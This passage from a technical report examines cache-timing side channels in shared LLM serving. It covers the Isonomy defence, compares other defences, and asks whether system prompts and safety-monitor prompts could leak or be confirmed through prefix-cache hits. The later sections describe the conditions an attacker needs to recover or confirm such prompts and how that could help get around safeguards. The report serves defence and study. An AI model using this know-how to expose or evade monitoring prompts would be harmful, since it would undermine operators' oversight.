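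step time ≈ a_0 + a_1 · N + a_2 · Σ n_i · (s_i + n_i / 2)

N is the number of tokens in the step. Of these, n_i come from request i, starting at position s_i in its prompt. The last term accounts for the extra work for tokens late in a prompt, which draw on more preceding text. The server fits the constants a_0, a_1 and a_2 using earlier steps. After it corrected for recent errors, its estimates were typically off by 2.2 to 2.4 milliseconds per step.

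Adding up the steps gives a predicted time B. The server cannot simply release hits at B, because a small consistent error would reveal them. The resulting advantage is about

0.4 · (average error) / (spread of the twin's times)

With a spread of 10 to 30 milliseconds, an average error of only 1 to 4 milliseconds would give an advantage of 0.05. The server therefore adds a random margin to B and applies the same rule to hits and misses:

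release time = max(time the token is ready, B + random margin)

If a miss would be ready after about 900 milliseconds and a hit is ready after 350, the server holds the hit's first token for a little over half a second and can work on other requests in the meantime. It sends the first token of an actual miss at about the same time, usually after only a brief wait. The method works only if the hit is ready before the same request would have been ready as a miss. The front end therefore sends a request to another machine for a hidden hit only if it expects the reply in time.

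Execution mode reserves the places in the server's steps that the twin's work would have occupied. It fills them with work from other waiting requests, or with meaningless tokens if none fits. It releases the reply when the twin's last step actually finishes, so it does not rely on predicted durations. This suits models whose step times are hard to predict, but the meaningless tokens waste computation.

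The reported token counts and the bill also follow the twin. A hidden hit shows no cached tokens, is billed as a miss, and has to count as a miss towards any rate limit, although the provider still saves the computation. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers with one request each, the bill would be 8.0 million units, as with separate caches, instead of the 1.1 million of a shared cache. The provider could pass on the savings only by lowering prices for everyone.

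### What Isonomy achieved and what it requires

Sun and Xiao tested Isonomy on two, four and eight machines with an eight-billion-parameter model. In both prediction and execution modes, the attacker's advantage stayed within measurement noise for cache hits on 2,048 and 7,168 tokens. An attacker who had to pick the victim's prompt from eight candidates was right in 11.5% of trials in prediction mode and 10.6% in execution mode, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Prediction mode also hid hits when a nearly idle machine rejoined the cluster. Under a simpler design, routing had revealed hits in this situation.

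Throughput differed greatly between the two modes. The table shows it as a percentage of unprotected sharing, on two busy machines:

| Method | Mostly conversations | More shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction mode | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Separate cache for each account | 94.5% | 80.2% |
| Execution mode | 47.7% | 51.2% |
| New salt for every request | 38.1% | 43.4% |

Prediction mode was faster than separate caches for each account, even though it also protected requests within an account. Execution mode was slow mainly because the server often had no suitable work to fill the reserved places. When Sun and Xiao put each conversation in its own group, far fewer hits needed hiding, and execution mode matched the speed of unprotected sharing.

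Hidden hits increase throughput but do not give users faster replies. In the conversation workload, prediction mode delayed hits by 340 milliseconds on average and misses by 19. It could not deliver 90% of first tokens within half a second on either workload, even at light load. With a limit of 1.25 seconds or more, it handled 93% to 98% as many conversation requests as unprotected sharing. An application that needs very fast replies would have to group its requests so that their hits stay visible.

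Larger clusters may lose more throughput. On traffic that included simulated attacks, prediction mode kept 95% to 97% of unprotected throughput on two to eight machines. Sun and Xiao estimate 85% to 86% for a cluster of 4,096 machines.

Mixture-of-experts models need extra care because they send each token through only some parts of the network, so the duration of a step depends on the text as well as its length. On one such model under light load, unmodified execution mode left the attacker an advantage of 0.68 to 0.80, almost as much as with no defence. Adjusted versions of both modes removed the signal in tests with three kinds of text.

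Isonomy also requires that customers cannot see one another's load, because delaying a reply does not hide a cache hit's effect on the requests waiting behind it. The load tests on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services found no visible effect, which suggests large services could meet this requirement.

A company that runs a model on one machine probably could not hide cache hits between users, since all their requests wait in the same queue. Separate caches are safer there because they prevent those hits.

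The design does not hide small numerical differences in the output, such as those that revealed many cache hits in OpenAI's embedding model. It also assumes that separate machines generate every token of the reply after the first.

### How the defences compare

The performance figures have different baselines. SafeKV, CacheSolidarity and Mirage gain most over separate caches when many users send the same text, and the workloads chosen to test them had plenty of such sharing. Isonomy's throughput is measured relative to full sharing, on workloads where more of the reuse was within the same account.

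| Defence | Measured cost or benefit | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing at least four tokens at a time | recomputes at most three extra tokens per request | about half of the text in the test; known documents |
| Counts in multiples of eight | no extra computation | long matches; reply times |
| KVGov (Addagada) | keeps an estimated 63% to 93% of the time saved | private text placed in the shared part |
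| SafeKV (Chu and colleagues) | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches | private text that the checks miss |
| CacheSolidarity (Pennas and colleagues) | up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches | a correct first guess; secrets in the first block |
| Mirage (Yan and Zhang) | up to about 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches; longer waits during a lockdown | each account's first guess; token counts; timing of other requests |
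| Fixed release time | 1.78 seconds of added delay on average | token counts; timing of other requests |
| Isonomy, prediction mode (Sun and Xiao) | about 98% of full-sharing throughput; hits held for about a third of a second | timing of other requests, if load is visible |
| Isonomy, execution mode (Sun and Xiao) | 48% to 51% of full-sharing throughput, or about 100% with each conversation in a group | timing of other requests, if load is visible |

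## Whether monitoring prompts and safety instructions could leak

Operators also send their own confidential text through shared caches, including safety instructions. Many put safety rules in the system prompt, ahead of the user's text. Some run a separate monitoring model, which follows its own monitoring prompt to check another model's inputs or outputs. Others use a classifier that has learned from labelled examples what to flag and needs no written instructions.

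The published evidence concerns only system prompts. Song and colleagues recovered parts of them in the laboratory, mostly short openings, and Sun and colleagues note that a cache hit can confirm that a supposedly leaked prompt is in use. No research paper appears to describe recovering a monitoring prompt through a cache, in a laboratory or on a commercial service. This is only weak evidence that monitoring prompts are safe, because none of the attacks described so far targeted one.

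### What the published attacks required

The attacks on prefix caches required three conditions at once. The attacker's requests had to share a cache domain with the protected text. The attacker had to control the request from its first token, because a prefix cache matches only from the beginning. The attacker also had to be able to detect a hit, for example from the reply time or the cached-token count.

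These conditions are enough to confirm a text the attacker already has, but recovering an unknown text takes more. According to Sun and colleagues, the feedback must distinguish one guess from another, and the attacker must be able to tell the victim's cache entry from their own. The route and the entry must last through many requests, the right continuation must be among the guesses, and the attacker's budget must cover the search. If any of these conditions fails, the attacker can't recover the text but may still confirm a known one.

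Public documents settle more of the three basic conditions for system prompts than for monitoring prompts:

| Condition | Safety rules in a system prompt | Monitoring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same cache domain | large providers publish their limits; gateways may not | the same limits apply if the monitor runs on an ordinary API account; otherwise only the operator knows |
| Control from the first token | depends on whether users can send requests without the application's instructions | depends on how the operator builds the monitor's requests |
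| Visible hit | API documentation shows whether replies include cached-token counts | depends on what the operator lets customers observe of the check |

AI laboratories describe their models' protections in system cards and safeguard reports. A reader can judge a monitor's exposure from such a document only if it states whether the monitor follows a written prompt, whether the server caches that prompt, who else can reuse the cache entry, and what a customer can observe. Knowing that a monitor exists, or how accurate it is, is not enough to determine these details.

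### Safety rules in a system prompt

Song and colleagues list safety rules among the usual contents of a system prompt, along with task definitions and examples. They say an attacker might steal a prompt to copy a valuable product or to get around the safety instructions in it. They also expect a stolen prompt to help with jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules), but they did not test whether the recovered text made this easier.

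Their results also provide little evidence about safety rules. The target prompts were synthetic, and the three recovered examples in the paper all come from travel-planning assistants. These examples describe the assistant's role and the itinerary it should produce, but contain no safety rules. An attack that starts at the first token and usually stops after a short opening would miss any rules further down.

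The laboratory setup met all three conditions. The chatbot and the attacker used the same model server, and the attacker could time the first token of a response. The chatbot put its system prompt before the user's text in one form of request, but in another it passed the text to the server unchanged, which gave the attacker control of the prompt from its first token. An application that always puts its own instructions first does not give its users that control.

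On a large commercial service, an attacker usually cannot meet both of the first two conditions. A user of an application shares the developer's cache domain but can only add text after the developer's instructions. Someone with a separate account at the provider can write the whole request, but the documented boundaries place it in a different cache domain.

Sun and colleagues' measurements show that customers of a gateway that pools its credentials can meet both conditions. Different teams that use one model server inside a company can also meet them. Song and colleagues point out that the agents sharing such a server often come from teams that do not trust one another. OSV's advisory on vLLM names a "valuable system prompt" as a possible target for anyone on the same server, although the test behind it measured only whether a match was detectable.

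### Confirming a leaked prompt

People often post what they believe to be a product's system prompt, and readers cannot easily tell whether it is genuine. According to Sun and colleagues, a cache hit can show that a prompt is in real use and not fabricated. The same test works for any text long enough to be cached, whatever its purpose.

An exact match is easier to get than it may seem. Of the 17 sets of coding-agent instructions that Sun and colleagues examined, 15 contained no details that changed between runs, such as a date or folder name. In the other two, the first such detail came after more than 98% of the text. A safety rule in the unchanging part would therefore be identical for every user. However, a copy with one wrong word near the top would miss the cache even if the rest were correct.

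A cache hit does not identify the sender, so if a supposedly leaked prompt has circulated widely, the hit may come from another reader trying it out. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using new random text, but nobody can do that when testing a prompt that is already public.

A miss does not prove that the prompt is fake. Suppose a posted prompt has a 50% chance of being genuine, and a test would detect a genuine one 60% of the time. After a miss, the chance that it is genuine is still

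0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

Most research on stealing system prompts uses a different method, in which the attacker persuades the model to repeat or translate its instructions. Training the model to refuse such requests does not prevent a cache leak, because the cache can leak the prompt even when the model's answer reveals nothing. But if the model can be persuaded, an attacker does not need the cache, so separating cache domains will not by itself keep a system prompt secret.

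### The prompt of a monitoring model

A monitor reads its instructions and the text it has to check. The operator has to put the instructions first to benefit from prefix caching, because they are the part that stays the same. The customer supplies only text later in the request, and so does not control the first token. The monitor's verdict and cached-token count go to the operator, so the customer cannot directly see a cache hit and may notice only a delay or a refusal.

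The cache domain depends on who runs the monitor. When an application developer runs one through an ordinary API account, the provider's published limits apply, so customers outside the developer's organization or workspace cannot reuse the monitor's cache entries. But a monitor in the same organization or workspace as the application it checks shares a cache domain with that application.

When a model provider runs the monitor itself, those limits do not establish whether the monitor's prompts could leak. They describe which customers can share entries with one another, but a provider could store its own safety traffic differently, and only the provider can say whether it does.

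A developer who sends monitoring traffic through a gateway with pooled credentials puts the monitoring prompt in a cache shared with the gateway's other customers. Sun and colleagues did not test monitoring prompts, but their method does not depend on what the text is for. Their results therefore suggest that another customer who already had the exact prompt could confirm its use on such a gateway. The results are much weaker evidence that someone without the prompt could recover it, because the one successful recovery involved eight words, each from a list of four.

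### Trained classifiers

Training stores a classifier's rules in the model's weights, while a prefix cache holds the keys and values computed from particular inputs. Someone who detected a hit in the classifier's cache might learn that it had processed a certain text, but would not learn its rules. If the classifier is an encoder-only model, it cannot reuse a shared prefix.

A safeguard called a "classifier" may still use a prompt. Some models classify texts according to a written policy that the operator supplies with each request, and that policy is exposed in the same way as a monitoring prompt. The most useful fact a public document can give about this kind of safeguard is therefore whether the model receives written instructions when it runs.

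A classifier that reuses cached work stores customers' text, so its cache needs the same separation between customers as the main model's cache. Song and colleagues also mention work by Debenedetti and colleagues on what output monitors and query filters can reveal about training data or requests. Separate prefix caches would not stop those leaks, because they come from the filters themselves.

### Whether safety text needs to be secret

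A leak matters less if the safeguard still works once people know its wording. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, holds that it should. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends keeping passwords and access keys out of the prompt and enforcing permissions in ordinary software that gives the same result every time. It also prefers using an independent system to inspect the output and check whether the model follows its rules.

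OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt includes a daily transfer limit of $5,000 per customer. If only the prompt enforces the limit, someone who knows about it may find a way around it. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, publishing it would not weaken it.

OWASP also argues that keeping a prompt secret offers limited protection, because people can work out many of an application's restrictions by using it and watching its answers. Preventing cache leaks does not stop them, and they can work out rules in a classifier's weights the same way.

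On August 3, 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list of risks, which replaced system prompt leakage with a broader entry called Hidden Context Exposure (OWASP, 2026). The security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else the model reads but the user does not see. Its advice is to assume that "hidden context is discoverable". A monitoring prompt fits the entry's description, although neither edition deals specifically with caches.

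The entry ranks eighth of ten, one place lower than its predecessor. The ranking mostly reflects professional opinion, since a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the weighting and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents made up the rest. It does not measure how often hidden instructions leak or how much harm follows.

Some developers go further than OWASP asks and publish their prompts or policies. A cache can then reveal only that someone is using the text. For example, the coding-agent instructions that Sun and colleagues examined were already public. The argument against publishing is that an adversary who knows exactly what a safeguard checks can adapt to it more easily.

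OWASP also considers disclosure potentially harmful. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry describes it as making other attacks more effective, with severity ranging from informational to critical depending on what the hidden text contains. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how far a safeguard may depend on secrecy.

A leak is easier to deal with for a spending limit than for a monitor, because software can enforce a limit exactly, while a monitor has to judge open-ended text, which no fixed rule can do. The operator can measure how much a monitor depends on secrecy by comparing its accuracy against testers who have read its prompt with its accuracy against testers who have not. A leak matters little if the difference is small. A large difference is a weakness to fix even if no cache ever leaks, since an employee or a misdirected log file could also reveal the prompt.

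### A separate cache domain for safety traffic

An operator can remove the first condition by giving the monitor a cache domain that no customer or application uses. Sun and colleagues' methods for separating customers, by provider account or by an identifier that outsiders cannot forge, also work here.

A monitor largely avoids the recomputation that makes separate caches expensive, because all its requests can belong to one group. Suppose its instructions are 3,000 tokens long and it checks 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each. As long as the instructions stay cached on one machine, the server has to process

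3,000 + 1,000 × 500 = 503,000 tokens

A cache shared by everybody would give the same number, because customers' ordinary requests do not begin with the monitor's instructions. Without any prefix cache, the server would process 3.5 million.

The texts the monitor checks belong to different customers, so one customer's cached text should not be reusable for another just because the same monitor reads both. Sun and colleagues' separation of shared instructions from private text would suit this case. It would change the total in the example only if different customers had sent texts with the same beginning.

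At a commercial provider, the monitor needs an account, workspace or organization whose cache the provider keeps separate. A new access key alone may not be enough. On an operator's own vLLM server, a secret cache salt would be enough. The shortage of cache domains is less of a problem here than for large gateways, because a monitor needs only one.

If the monitor's credential stops working, the software should not fall back on a shared one, just as it should not for customers' requests. The monitor then can't check the main model's reply, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to hold back the reply or let it through unchecked.

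### A marker that reveals misplaced text

Sun and colleagues also suggest a way to detect failures of this separation. The operator adds a unique random marker, called a canary, to the protected text. If a cache hit later shows that the marked text is in a domain where it does not belong, the cause may be, for example, a gateway that dropped an identifier or a retry that used the wrong credential.

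Because the marker has 128 random bits, the chance that any given unrelated prompt contains it is 1 in 2^128, so a match is almost certainly not a coincidence. Placing the marker at the top of the prompt also prevents anyone with an unmarked copy from matching the text that follows. This protection ends if the marker leaks with the prompt.

The marker can reveal a leak only after it has happened. Sun and colleagues mention the idea only briefly and did not test it as an alarm, although their experiments used random text in much the same way. A hit could come from a configuration error or from someone who copied the prompt and its marker, and a miss proves little, as with a leaked prompt.

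Checking for the marker can store the protected text in the domain it was supposed to stay out of, because the request itself contains that text. A later check may then find only the operator's own copy. An operator with its own servers can avoid this by examining the cache's records instead. Customers of a commercial service would need the provider's help. Sun and colleagues recommend that providers report which account, namespace and group of credentials finally handled each request.

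Random markers in a prompt reduced accuracy in some of Sun and colleagues' tests, so an operator who adds one to a monitoring prompt should measure the monitor's accuracy again before relying on it.
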